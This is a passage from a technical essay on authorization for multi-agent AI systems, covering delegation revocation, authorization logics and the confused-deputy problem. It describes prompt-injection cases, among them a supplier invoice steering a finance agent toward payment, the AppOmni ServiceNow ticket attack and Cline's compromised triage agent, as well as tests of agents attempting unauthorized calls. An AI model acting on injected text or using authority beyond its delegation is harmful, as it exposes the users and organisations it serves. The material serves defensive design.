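Revocation is harder when an agent has received the same permission from several sources. In an example from *VERA* (2026), a scheduling agent and a billing agent have both authorised a task agent. If one withdraws its grant, the task agent should lose only the authority that depended on that grant. None of the existing mechanisms that *VERA* compares defines exactly which authority that is when agents have several grantors and belong to different organisations.

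Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, show that a system can't work this out from current access alone. One of their examples has two versions, or worlds, that differ only in who issued the third grant. An organisation, a manager agent and a worker agent share a message channel:

| Time | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The organisation lets the manager post and pass on the permission | Same |
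| 2 | The manager grants the permission to the worker | Same |
| 3 | The manager grants it to the worker again | The organisation grants it to the worker directly |
| 31 | The organisation revokes its grant to the manager | Same |
| 32 | The worker asks to post: deny | The worker asks to post: allow |

In both worlds, the manager and the worker can post just before the revocation. A complete table of who can reach whom through chains of grants would also be the same. But in world A both of the worker's grants depend on the manager, while in world B one comes directly from the organisation and remains valid after the revocation.

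Choi and colleagues treat two histories as equivalent only if every future sequence of grants, revocations and uses would be valid after both or after neither. They prove in Theorem 1 that, for a single permission and N ≥ 2 agents besides the owner (here, the organisation), at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) histories have the same current reachability between every pair of principals, but no two of these histories are equivalent.

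Take an owner and four agents. In every history, the owner grants the permission to agent 1, who passes it to agent 2, who passes it to agent 3, who passes it to agent 4. Each of them can already reach everyone further along the chain. Six more grants could therefore exist without changing who can reach whom:

- from the owner to agent 2, 3 or 4
- from agent 1 to agent 3 or 4
- from agent 2 to agent 4

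Each of the six optional grants may be present or absent, which gives 2⁶ = 64 histories with the same reachability. Later revocations can reveal which of these grants exist. For example, if the owner and agent 2 revoke any grants they have made to agent 3, agent 3 can still use the permission only if agent 1 has also granted it. Any two of the 64 histories differ in at least one optional grant, so at least one test of this kind distinguishes them. With ten agents there are 45 optional grants and about 35 trillion histories.

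### How much a system has to remember

Theorem 2 shows that, for a fixed number of permissions, the memory an exact system needs grows in proportion to N without revocation and to N² with unrestricted revocation. Without revocation, the system only has to store which agents have each permission, which takes one bit per agent. Once grants can be revoked, it has to store which grants exist. Each of the N agents could have received a permission from the owner or any of the other N − 1 agents, so there are N² possible grants of each permission.

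A rule that each agent may have only one grantor reduces the requirement to the order of N log N. These are the approximate numbers of bits for one permission, leaving out a single extra state that the proofs use for invalid histories:

| Agents | No revocation | Revocation, one grantor per agent | Revocation, any number of grantors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 660 | 10,000 |

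The one-grantor rule removes backup routes. In world B, the worker could keep its grant from either the manager or the organisation, but not both, and it would lose access if that grantor withdrew. Saving memory is hardly a reason to accept this, since 10,000 bits is only 1.25 kilobytes. The quadratic growth matters more for any scheme meant to replace the list of grants with a short summary.

Current access is the same in worlds A and B, so a trust score computed only from current access must be the same too. No threshold on that score could refuse the worker in one world and allow it in the other. A score based on behaviour would have the same problem if the agents had behaved alike in both worlds.

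The theorems do not rule out encoding grants as a number. The six optional grants in the four-agent example could be written as six binary digits, giving a number from 0 to 63 from which a program could recover every grant. With enough digits, a number could encode any set of grants. But the number would be a list of grants in another notation. A value of 40 would not mean more trust than a value of 20, so comparing the number with a threshold would make no sense.

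A record of one valid delegation chain can also be incomplete. In world B, the worker has one chain through the manager and another directly from the organisation. If the system saves only the first, it will wrongly refuse the worker at time 32. The worker could avoid this by keeping both grants and presenting the second, provided the system accepts it.

Choi and colleagues also calculate a minimum error rate for incomplete summaries. If each optional grant is equally likely to be present or absent, and a summary keeps half of the information about them, any method that relies only on that summary will get at least 11 per cent of questions about a randomly chosen grant wrong, on average. More reasoning can't lower this limit because it can't recover the missing information.

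### Whether models can keep the record

ResidualAuth tests models on pairs of episodes that require opposite answers, like worlds A and B. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that always allows the request would be right in half the episodes but solve no pairs, and one that guesses at random would solve a quarter of the pairs.

Four open models, Qwen3.6, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and Mistral Small 4, first worked from an extract of the events, at most 256 tokens long. Mistral Small 4 solved two of the 16 pairs and the others solved none. When a trusted system also supplied the correct decision for the current request, Mistral Small 4 solved 15 pairs and the others solved all 16. This shows that the models can use a correct answer, but not that they can work it out.

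In a test, GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs with the full history and none with a 256-token extract. The two extracts in each pair were identical, so no model could have used them to tell the episodes apart.

Choi and colleagues then asked Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 to keep their own records. Each model received 64 events in eight batches and rewrote its record, of up to 1,024 tokens, after each batch without seeing earlier batches again. The researchers waited until the record was finished to reveal a further revocation and the request the model had to judge. For comparison, the models also answered with the full history or with an exact ledger of the grants still in force before that revocation.

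| Information available | Qwen3.6, pairs correct out of 96 | Gemma 4, pairs correct out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ledger | 94 | 88 |
| Full history | 90 | 86 |
| The model's own record | 57 | 61 |

The exact ledger never exceeded 833 tokens, so lack of space does not explain the gap. Some records were faulty. In the 32 pairs where an earlier revocation should have removed dependent grants, Gemma often kept a grant but dropped the one it came from, which made at least one record in each pair invalid. In other cases, Gemma misused a good record. In 30 of the 32 pairs that involved expiry, ordinary software could answer four test questions correctly from Gemma's records, but Gemma itself answered them correctly in only 15 of those 30.

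The prompt's wording could have affected the answers, because it described the exact ledger as complete but warned that the model's own record might have gaps. The comparison also covered only two mid-sized open models, so the size of the difference in results may not carry over to current frontier models.

A final experiment tested what happens when a model gets the decision wrong. Qwen3.6 went through 128 episodes under advisory checks, where the system carried out whatever the model proposed, and another 128 with a hard gate that compared each proposal with a trusted ledger. It made eight unauthorized attempts in each set. All eight took effect under the advisory checks, and the gate blocked all eight. The model solved no pairs in either set, so the gate prevented harm without improving the model's judgement. A gate also can't help when a model refuses a request it should carry out.

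A check gives weaker protection if the model can skip it. In another test, Qwen3.6 could ask a trusted tool for the correct decision. It solved all 32 pairs with its reasoning mode off, but with reasoning on it used the tool in only 24 of 64 episodes and solved 12 pairs. It answered correctly every time it used the tool.

Choi and colleagues list several limits. The theorems assume that permissions don't affect one another and that any agent with a permission may also pass it on. The experiments used a few models and artificial episodes built to fixed patterns, and did not test a working deployment or a gate with an out-of-date ledger. An out-of-date ledger is a practical risk for Alice. If her 15:00 revocation hasn't reached the gate when the report agent tries to send its email, the gate will find a valid grant and let the email through.

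## Authorization logics

When the report agent asks to send its email, the mail server may hold three signed grants, its own list of account owners and perhaps a revocation notice. An authorization logic gives the server exact rules for deciding whether these together allow the email. The server treats each signed message as a statement by its signer, and it carries out a request only if the rules allow that request to be derived from the signed statements and the server's own policy.

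Many of these logics build on one developed around 1990 at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) sets out the theory, and *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes a working security system designed with it.

### "Says", "controls" and "speaks for"

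The logic has three basic forms of statement:

- **A says s:** principal A makes the statement s, which may be a fact or a request.
- **A controls s:** if A says s, then s holds. For a request, this means the server should carry it out. An access control list for s is a list of the principals who control s.
- **A speaks for B:** whatever A says, B says too.

Keys count as principals. A signature shows only which key signed a message, but if the server has established that the key speaks for the report agent, it can conclude that the agent made the statement.

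"Speaks for" hands over everything B could say. Lampson and colleagues mention a restricted version that applies only to some statements, such as requests to read a file. Writing T for the set of statements it covers, Alice's example needs three rules:

- **Speaking:** if A speaks for B on T, A says s, and s is in T, then B says s.
- **Handoff:** if A says that B speaks for A on T, then B speaks for A on T.
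- **Control:** if A controls s and A says s, then s holds.

Lampson and colleagues justify handoff by noting that B could ask A to make each statement, with the same effect. The rule causes trouble when A is a group, because every member speaks for the group and could add new members. For this reason, Abadi and colleagues refuse to adopt it as a general axiom. The proof below uses the rule only for Alice and individual agents.

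### Proving that the email may go

Let m be the request "send this summary to Alice", made at 15:00. The sets in the three grants are:

- T₁: inbox:read, ledger:read and mail:send to Alice
- T₂: ledger:read and mail:send to Alice
- T₃: mail:send to Alice

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice controls m | The mail server's policy |
| 2 | Alice says the orchestrator speaks for Alice on T₁ | Signed grant |
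| 3 | The orchestrator says the finance agent speaks for the orchestrator on T₂ | Signed grant |
| 4 | The finance agent says the report agent speaks for the finance agent on T₃ | Signed grant |
| 5 | The report agent says m | Signed request |
| 6 | The report agent speaks for the finance agent on T₃ | Handoff, line 4 |
| 7 | The finance agent says m | Speaking, lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | The finance agent speaks for the orchestrator on T₂ | Handoff, line 3 |
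| 9 | The orchestrator says m | Speaking, lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | The orchestrator speaks for Alice on T₁ | Handoff, line 2 |
| 11 | Alice says m | Speaking, lines 9 and 10 |
| 12 | m holds | Control, lines 1 and 11 |

The logic enforces attenuation by requiring the request to belong to T₃, T₂ and T₁ in turn. The conclusion holds only until the first of its premises expires, in this case at 18:00.

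Let p be the request "pay this supplier", and suppose the payment service trusts Alice on payments. A line in an invoice misleads the finance agent into requesting p. The service can write "the finance agent says p", but p is not in T₂, so the speaking rule does not let it derive "the orchestrator says p". Misleading the orchestrator as well would not get the payment approved, because p is not in T₁ either. The service refuses because it has no proof that the payment is allowed, even though it has not proved that the payment is forbidden.

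If the orchestrator merely passes on the invoice, the correct statement is "the orchestrator says that the supplier says p". No rule removes "the supplier says" unless the service's policy gives the supplier control over p. This protects the service only if the runtime records the source correctly. If a model repeats the supplier's demand as its own request and the runtime signs it, the statement becomes "the orchestrator says p".

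The finance agent's company credential would appear in the logic as a policy that the finance agent controls p. "The finance agent says p" then proves p in one step, without using Alice's chain.

### Acting on someone's behalf

Line 11 reads "Alice says m" and does not mention the three agents involved. Abadi and colleagues keep the intermediaries visible by treating combinations of principals as principals themselves.

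"B quoting A" says s when B says that A says s. B may be mistaken or lying about what A said. "B for A" is stronger because it also requires A to have delegated to B. In the design by Lampson and colleagues, B must sign an acceptance too, since a statement by "B for A" rests on the authority of both.

Abadi and colleagues define "B for A" using an imaginary delegation server. "B for A" says s when both B and the server say that A says s. To delegate to B, A states that whenever B quotes A, the server quotes A too. Nobody has to run the server, so it can't be attacked.

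An access list can name a combination of principals, such as a machine acting for a user. In one example, a file server refuses to let a workstation known to be malicious read a user's files, even though the user has logged in to it and delegated authority to it. A payment service could accept requests from the finance agent but refuse those from "the finance agent for Alice", provided the agent states whom it is working for.

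Alice's email would come from "the report agent for (the finance agent for (the orchestrator for Alice))". Abadi and colleagues propose a practical checking method that compares such a chain with a list entry position by position, so an entry for three agents does not match a chain of two. An entry can allow any number of hops within a named group, which helps if the company cannot predict how many agents will handle a task.

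### Depth limits and joint approval

Li, Grosof and Feigenbaum (2003), in *Delegation Logic*, object that "speaks for" is too coarse for access control because it delegates all of a principal's authority. In the original logic, Alice could limit the delegation by adopting a role, such as "Alice as reader", and delegating only that role's authority. The sets in the proof above also limit what is delegated. The objection is therefore a good reason not to use the unrestricted relation for agents, but it does not apply to logics that restrict it.

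Delegation Logic attaches a permission and a depth to each delegation. Alice's grant for email would read:

Alice delegates mailToAlice^3 to Orchestrator

A depth of 1 allows no further delegation, so a depth of 3 allows two more hops. The proof above had no depth limit, since the handoff rule would have let the report agent bring in a fourth agent.

The designers of SPKI rejected numerical limits on delegation depth because nobody can predict the right limit. Li and colleagues reply that whether it can be predicted depends on the application. For example, a company may want employees to use a permission themselves and also pass it to a temporary key on their laptops. A depth limit of 2 permits this, but SPKI's yes-or-no field could do so only by allowing unlimited delegation.

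The language can also require joint approval:

Company delegates approvePayment^1 to threshold(2, [Bea, Carlos, Dina])

Any two of the three can now approve a payment. Approvers can have different weights, or the rule can accept any two people the company has certified as managers, so that adding a manager does not require a new policy. A threshold counts approvals without checking that they are independent, and approvals from agents running on the same model may not be.

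Delegation Logic can also pass authority to anyone who has a given attribute. Li and colleagues give the example of a bookshop that wants to offer students a discount. If certificates can only pass permissions from one key to another, the university may have to issue each student a separate certificate for every shop's offer. When a certificate can instead state that someone is a student, the university issues one per student, and each shop decides what discount to give.

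### Letting the requester find the proof

In *Proof-Carrying Authentication*, Appel and Felten (1999) used higher-order logic so that companies could define their own kinds of delegation without adding new rules to every server. In this logic, a statement can refer to all statements or all properties of statements. A company can define a term such as "trusted certification authority" and prove the rules for using it from a small common core.

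This logic is undecidable, so no program can correctly settle every question in it. Appel and Felten therefore make the requester supply a proof, so the server only has to check each step. In their main example, a client asks to read a file. Her proof has five premises, of which three come from the server's policy and two are digital signatures.

In Alice's case, the report agent's runtime would send the twelve lines above. The proof could come from any source, even a language model the company does not trust, because the mail server would refuse a proof with a faulty step. The server would first have to disclose the relevant part of its policy, because the requester cannot build a proof from premises it does not have.

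Signed statements can include conditions for expiry and revocation. Alice can sign "if the mail server's clock shows a time before 18:00, then the orchestrator speaks for me on T₁", or "unless I have revoked this grant, the orchestrator speaks for me on T₁". To use the second statement, the requester also needs a current signed list showing that Alice has not revoked the grant. In *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*, Bauer, Schneider and Felten turned proof-carrying authorization into a working system for websites.

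### Languages that always reach a decision

Other designers restricted the language so that the server could find the answer itself. Many started from Datalog, a language of if-then rules for databases. Datalog rules combine known facts but cannot construct new objects, so a finite set of facts has a finite set of consequences and the search always ends. Binder, which John DeTreville published in 2002, adds "says" to Datalog, so one service can use another's signed conclusions in its own rules.

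SecPAL, by Becker, Fournet and Gordon (2007), in *Design and Semantics of a Decentralized Authorization Language*, uses sentences close to English:

- MailServer says Alice can say∞ x can email Alice
- Alice says ReportAgent can email Alice if currentTime() ≤ 18:00

Before 18:00, the server concludes from these statements that the report agent can email Alice. The symbol ∞ means that Alice may let others make such statements for her. If it were 0, only her own statements would count.

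SecPAL has just three rules. The first applies an assertion when its conditions hold. The second lets one principal adopt another's statement if it has said that the other can make it. For example, a mail server can adopt Alice's statement if it has said that she can make it. The third covers "can act as": if one principal can act as another, everything that applies to the other also applies to it.

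Becker and colleagues point out that an agent can defeat the depth limits in Delegation Logic. A report agent that may not delegate further can still publish a rule that it supports any email an archive agent supports, which has the same effect as delegating. SecPAL's "can say₀" prevents this by requiring the conclusion to follow from the report agent's statements alone, but no authorization language can stop the report agent from signing whatever the archive agent sends it.

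These are the known costs of deciding a request:

| System | Main restrictions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full calculus of Abadi and colleagues | None | Undecidable |
| Their general access problem | The server considers list entries one at a time, and membership rules have a single name as their conclusion | Exponential time |
| Their practical version | Membership rules link only single names, and quoting appears only within roles and "for" | Fast unless policies contain many joint signatures |
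| Proof-carrying authorization | None | Finding a proof is undecidable, but checking one is simple |
| Delegation Logic | Limited variables per rule, and limits on questions about who has received a delegation | Polynomial time |
| SecPAL | Safety conditions on variables, and constraints that a program can check in polynomial time | Polynomial in the number of facts, for fixed rules |

Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, whereas exponential time can multiply with each item added to the input. Abadi and colleagues attribute the exponential time to combining joint statements with quoting, since the problem is manageable with either one alone.

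SecPAL's safety conditions ensure that every variable in a constraint has a value by the time the server checks the constraint. They also rule out a bare statement that anyone can read a file, so the policy author has to add a condition such as "x is a user". This seems a minor restriction, since the conditions guarantee an answer.

The 1990s design was also practical. Wobber, Abadi and colleagues report in *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* that their implementation was efficient enough for a substantial user community.

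### From certificates to conclusions

A certificate is evidence that a key signed a statement, and a logic determines what follows from that statement. Writing out the proof can therefore expose a missing check, such as the check on who must sign later tokens, which Asor's draft lacks. In the proof above, the orchestrator must sign the grant in line 3. If a stranger signed it, the server could write only "the stranger says the finance agent speaks for the orchestrator on T₂", and the handoff rule would not apply.

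Harder problems can also go unnoticed when a format lacks a precise logic. SPKI's reduction rule keeps the permissions that two certificates share, which is easy for a list such as T₁. But SPKI also allows patterns, such as all files whose names start with a given prefix. Li and colleagues cite work showing that the overlap of two such patterns sometimes has no finite description in SPKI's notation. Becker and colleagues cite an analysis showing that the SPKI/SDSI checking algorithm misses some valid conclusions.

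The logic in turn depends on the certificates. The calculus by Abadi and colleagues does not cover timestamps or replayed messages, so the server needs another way to check that "the report agent says m" is a new request and not a replay of an earlier one.

### Making policies easier to write

Becker and colleagues observed in 2007 that declarative policy languages were not widely used, and conjectured that poor usability was a major reason. SecPAL's near-English sentences are one response and make a rule easier to read, but whoever writes the rule still has to foresee how it will combine with other people's rules.

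Li and colleagues want whoever writes a policy to be able to compute everything it implies and compare that with what they intended. For example, the company could list everyone who can email Alice and find a former supplier on the list before anything went wrong.

Another option is to derive agents' permissions from the ones people already have. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, do this with a graph of relationships, such as "Alice delegates to the orchestrator". Their system lets an agent view a folder only if three conditions hold:

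- Some person may view the folder.
- A chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent.
- The agent has an active session in a scope that covers the folder.

The paper proves that every permission an agent receives meets the corresponding conditions, and that adding agents does not change what people may do. A company can therefore keep its existing rules for staff and add a layer for agents.

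The proof does not show that each delegation was meant to cover the permission in question, because the second condition requires a chain of delegations but the links need not mention that permission. Suppose Alice may both view and edit the ledger, and the company applies the system to both permissions. An agent she wanted only to view the ledger could meet the same three conditions for editing it. To prevent this, someone has to attach suitable conditions to the delegations or define narrower scopes. Ibrahim and Li leave the exact ordering of permissions to each company. They include full "speaks for" among six types of delegation and equate it with impersonation. The other five limit scope, circumstances, depth or time, or require several approvers.

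Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. In the largest synthetic test, with 1,000 users and about 786,000 relationships, the median check took 6.8 milliseconds with the agent layer and 5.3 without it. The mean check time more than doubled because a few checks were much slower.

### From a request to a formula

Alice asked for a summary of the invoices in her inbox. She did not write T₁, and several formulas fit her request. The orchestrator might need her whole inbox or only messages with invoices attached. "Invoices" could mean this month's or all of them. She did not mention the ledger, which the finance agent needs to check the amounts. The logic works equally well with any of these readings. If the translation allowed mail to anyone, an email to the supplier would have a valid proof.

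Ibrahim and Li describe Potti's proposal, Intent-Based Access Control, in which a language model translates a user's prompt into tool permissions and stores them as relationships that ordinary software can check. They contrast this with their own work, which specifies how authority passes between agents once someone has delegated it. The two approaches could be combined, with a model drafting the root grant and the delegation rules ensuring that it never exceeds Alice's own permissions. The grant could still allow more than she wanted.

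The earlier experiment on file permissions for terminal tasks suggests that such drafts would be too narrow in some places and too broad in others. File permissions are also simpler than a language with conditions and delegation, so success with them would not guarantee success with a full policy.

One advantage of a formal draft over a request in English is that software can work out the draft's consequences. Before the task starts, the system could tell Alice that the report agent may email only her, and only until 18:00. It could also compare two possible translations of her request, find an action that only one of them allows, and ask her whether to allow it. She might not know whether to grant access to "messages labelled invoice" or "messages with attachments", but she could say whether the orchestrator should open a message from her doctor with a scan attached.

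Some instructions can't be translated exactly into a policy. Suppose Alice adds, "Don't contact suppliers unless it's urgent." A policy can treat "this is urgent" as a statement and specify who controls it. If Alice controls it, the agents have to ask her each time. If a model controls it, they can work without her, but a supplier who writes "URGENT" in an invoice may cause the model to classify the matter as urgent, which would permit contact.

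## The confused deputy

The finance agent has its own company credential for payments, which the limits on Alice's grants do not cover. If a line in an invoice leads the agent to use that credential, the agent becomes a confused deputy.

### Hardy's compiler

The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file called STAT in the system directory SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

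The billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Both programs worked as designed. The compiler was supposed to use its licence to write its statistics, and the permissions of the user who ran it to write the debugging output. Its code handled the two outputs separately, but a request to open a file contained only the file's name, and didn't specify whose authority the compiler meant to use. If the request had included this, the operating system could have checked the user's own permissions on BILL and refused.

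Hardy shows why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could reject any file in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to files there. It could reject BILL by name, but the directory contained other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare instead added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by choosing which of its two authorities to use. This would have prevented the overwriting, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some authorities had nothing to do with files. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

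He concluded that the system should use capabilities. The compiler would have one for STAT, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to BILL could not supply a capability for it.

### A formal condition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define the problem for agents that use tools. They represent permissions as a set R of pairs, where (a, b) means that a may access b. An agent working for an authenticated user is a confused deputy if it accesses a resource for which

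(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R

In one example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The agent can access the personnel database for administrative work, but the employee cannot. If the agent shows the salaries, it uses its own permissions when it should use the employee's.

In the invoice example, suppose Alice may read invoices but not make payments. The supplier's line reaches the finance agent in a message from the orchestrator, and the finance agent requests the payment. R contains (finance agent, payments) but not (Alice, payments), and the agent is working on Alice's task, so the condition holds. The payment service cannot detect the problem because it receives a valid credential from a known caller. Surapani and colleagues trace a nearly identical failure to the preceding handover, where the orchestrator passed on the request but not the read-only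 limit on the user's task.

The definition depends on who started the task. If Alice's manager, who may make payments, had asked for the same summary, the line could have caused the same payment, but the condition would not hold because (manager, payments) is in R. Siu and colleagues would call this case an indirect prompt injection, which they define as one where the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and the action does not serve the user's task. The second condition is necessary because agents often should act on text from strangers. For example, a user who asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website wants it to obey "bake at 350°F".

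Under the broader definition introduced earlier, the agent is a confused deputy in both versions of the invoice case, because the supplier has no authority to order a payment. Detecting this requires knowing which input caused the action. Siu and colleagues call the function that would identify that input "instruction attribution" and present it as an ideal that real systems can only approximate. A second function would trace the input to its source, which in Alice's pipeline means tracing the orchestrator's message back to the supplier.

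### One payment under four representations

Under the thresholds in the earlier example, payments require a trust score of 0.99. Suppose the finance agent has earned that score by paying bills correctly for months, while the supplier has a score of 0.2. If the payment service checks only its caller's score, it will accept a request the supplier makes through the finance agent, so the agent's good record makes it more useful to an attacker.

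The service could instead use the lowest score of anyone whose text the agent has read, which here is 0.2. David C recommends a similar rule in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If the service applied this rule to every permission, it would also block Alice's summary, because an agent with a score of 0.2 can neither read the ledger nor send email. The company could apply the rule only to dangerous actions such as payments, but it would then be deciding permissions action by action again.

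An access list has the same weakness if it contains only the deputy's name. The finance agent is on the payment service's list, so the payment goes through. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) attributes this weakness to the separation between naming a resource and having the right to use it. In Hardy's case, the user supplied the name BILL and the compiler supplied the right to write to that file. The paper calls authority that a program uses without selecting it "ambient authority", and compares it to a door that opens automatically when an authorized person approaches.

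With capabilities, a request to use a resource has to include the right to use it. The supplier has no payment capability to send, and neither does the orchestrator. If the finance agent can use only the capabilities that came with Alice's task, it can read the ledger and delegate the email to her, but it can't pay anyone. The runtime has to enforce this by keeping the company's payment capability out of Alice's task, because the agent can still select that capability if it has access to it.

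The capability also has to be narrow. Surapani and colleagues point out that a capability for a whole email service still authorises too much. A capability for the company's bank account would have the same problem, because the payee would be ordinary text that an invoice could supply. A capability to pay one named supplier a fixed sum would leave the agent less to decide.

The service could also treat the caller as a compound principal, labelled "the finance agent for Alice", and require both to have permission. It would then refuse the request because Alice lacks permission, even though the finance agent has it. If the model writes this label, text in an invoice could lead it to present the payment as the company's own business, so the runtime should set the label from a record of whose task is running. Surapani and colleagues consider checking both agent and user at the service the closest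 approach to complete mediation, but it requires agents, identity providers and services to agree on a common format.

The table covers the case where the manager delegates the same three permissions as Alice and the finance agent cannot access the company's payment capability during the task.

| What the payment service checks | Alice started the task | Her manager started the task |
|---|---|---|
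| The finance agent's trust score | pays | pays |
| An access list that includes the finance agent | pays | pays |
| The finance agent and the user together | refuses | pays |
| A capability supplied with the task | refuses | refuses |

The compound check fails in the manager's case because it uses all her permissions, whereas the capability check uses only those she delegated for this task. A service could combine the two by checking the compound principal against the task's grant.

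### When the deputy is a language model

Surapani and colleagues write that the confused deputy "cannot arise" if every component can use only the authority in references it holds. Miller and colleagues claim only that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confusion. It does not guarantee this, because a program must still use each authority for its intended purpose. They give the example of someone who tries every key on the ring to open a locked door, and so gets no benefit from being able to tell the keys apart. They advise labeling each key with its purpose on receiving it.

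A programmer could have applied that advice to Hardy's compiler by giving one capability to the part that wrote statistics and another to the part that wrote debugging output. A language model has no such separate parts. It reads Alice's request, the orchestrator's message, the invoice and the descriptions of its tools as one input, and any of that text can influence which tool it chooses. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), the ambiguity in the traditional problem was about which principal the deputy served, but with a language model it is about what the principal intended.

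David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, and he doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equally complete fix.

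The weaker claim by Miller and colleagues therefore seems the right one for language models. Suppose Alice is allowed to make payments and asks the finance agent to pay the March invoice from her usual print shop. Her grant includes a capability for one payment of up to £500. Another invoice in the same batch contains a note that it is overdue and must be paid first, and the model pays that one instead. The capability is genuine, every link in the chain is valid, the amount is within the limit, and Alice has permission to pay. But the payment resulted from a stranger's text, not her request.

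A more informative grant would help only partly. Miller and colleagues noted that SPKI had no secure way to tie a certificate to the message it arrived with, so the recipient could not be sure what the certificate was for. A newer format could add that link, so the finance agent would know that the payment capability belonged to the request about the print shop. But the model would still have to act on that information, unless other software checked the payee against the request.

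*AGENTCAP* makes agents declare an intent with each request, such as paying a bill, and issues a token only if the policy allows that intent for the action. The model writes the declaration itself, so the paper does not treat it as evidence of good behaviour. In Alice's case, "paying a bill" would accurately describe both payments. Its separate check on where the payee's name came from is more useful here, provided Alice's request named the print shop and the policy marks the other invoice as untrusted.

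With GPT-4o, that check also failed to stop 9 per cent of InjecAgent attacks and some AgentDojo attacks. Some of these aimed only to change the model's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. In others, the policy did not protect the argument the attacker chose, or the attacker's value came through a field nobody had marked as untrusted.

### Tool access without a check on each call

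In many systems, nothing checks the payee. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes between deciding which tools an agent may use, which he calls capability gating, and deciding whether to allow a call with particular values. "Capability" here means access to a tool, not an unforgeable token. A tool's input format can ensure that an account number is well formed, but not that the company wants to pay that account.

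He examined specific versions of the public code of three toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payments company. All three could restrict which tools an agent had, but by default none checked the values in a call against a policy and blocked calls that violated it. Developers can add such a check themselves. This agrees with what Dantuluri and Sundi found for LangGraph. The audit did not cover Stripe's own servers, which may check more.

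To show the effect, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. Under the default settings, a mock payment system accepted the change. He then sent the same call through ScopeGate, a program he wrote to sit between the model and its tools. ScopeGate refused the call because the account was not on a list of verified accounts. It checks that its policy covers the tool, that restricted arguments have permitted values, that any amount is within a limit, and that the request includes any key the policy requires to prevent accidental repeats. It refuses the call if any check fails or causes an error. No part of the policy may come from a model, because text that corrupts a call could corrupt the policy too.

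| Test of ScopeGate | Unauthorized calls attempted | Unauthorized calls allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written attempts to get past the checks | 48 | 0 |
| The model GLM-5.2 as attacker, told why each call failed, over 40 rounds | 29 | 0 |
| The model Latam-GPT as a payment agent, over 10 runs | 10 | 0 |

In the GLM-5.2 test, nine of the other rounds produced malformed calls and two produced legitimate ones, which ScopeGate allowed. The hand-written tests also exposed a bug in an earlier version of ScopeGate, which refused a payment only if the amount was greater than the limit. The special value "not a number" is never greater than anything, so a payment with that value got through.

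ScopeGate also accepted all ten legitimate calls in a separate test, but ten calls are too few to show that it rarely blocks legitimate ones. A gate that refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still accept ten in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The results for unauthorized calls are more convincing, though they mainly show that the program correctly compares values with a list.

ScopeGate's published decision procedure does not check whom the agent is acting for. If a supplier on the verified list sent the invoice and requested early payment of a sum below the limit, ScopeGate would allow the payment even if Alice had no right to request it. Such a gate does not detect a confused deputy, but it limits the harm one can do.

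### Documented cases

The clearest multi-agent case comes from AppOmni, a security company that studied agents in ServiceNow, a platform businesses use for support tickets and other internal work. By default, agents deployed to the same channel could find and recruit one another. An AppOmni researcher, whose account could create tickets but not read other people's, put instructions in the text of a ticket. When an administrator with all the necessary permissions had an agent process that ticket, the agent recruited a more powerful one, which copied confidential text from another ticket into the researcher's. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during the test.

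The agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who started the task, not those of the ticket's author. ServiceNow told AppOmni that it intended this behaviour, and clarified its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) reported the finding in November and quotes the researcher as saying that it "isn't a bug in the AI" but follows from default settings. The case was a test, not an attack on a customer. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents.

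The administrator could read both tickets, so the condition from Siu and colleagues does not hold here, and a check of the agent and the administrator together would have allowed the copying. A grant limited to reading and categorising one ticket would have blocked the copying, as long as the second agent also had to work under that grant. AppOmni advises requiring human approval for powerful tools and putting agents with different duties in separate teams.

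Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes a case that led to real misuse, although it involved one language-model agent and ordinary automated software. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, set up an agent in December 2025 to sort incoming bug reports, which anyone with a GitHub account could submit. The agent could run commands, read the project's code and edit bug reports, but it had no permission to publish software. It shared temporary storage with an automated release process that had the publishing credentials, so an attacker who misled the agent could also interfere with that process.

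A security researcher reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then tried to replace its credentials and deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the exposed credential to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed a harmless, unrelated program. Cline replaced that version about eight hours later.

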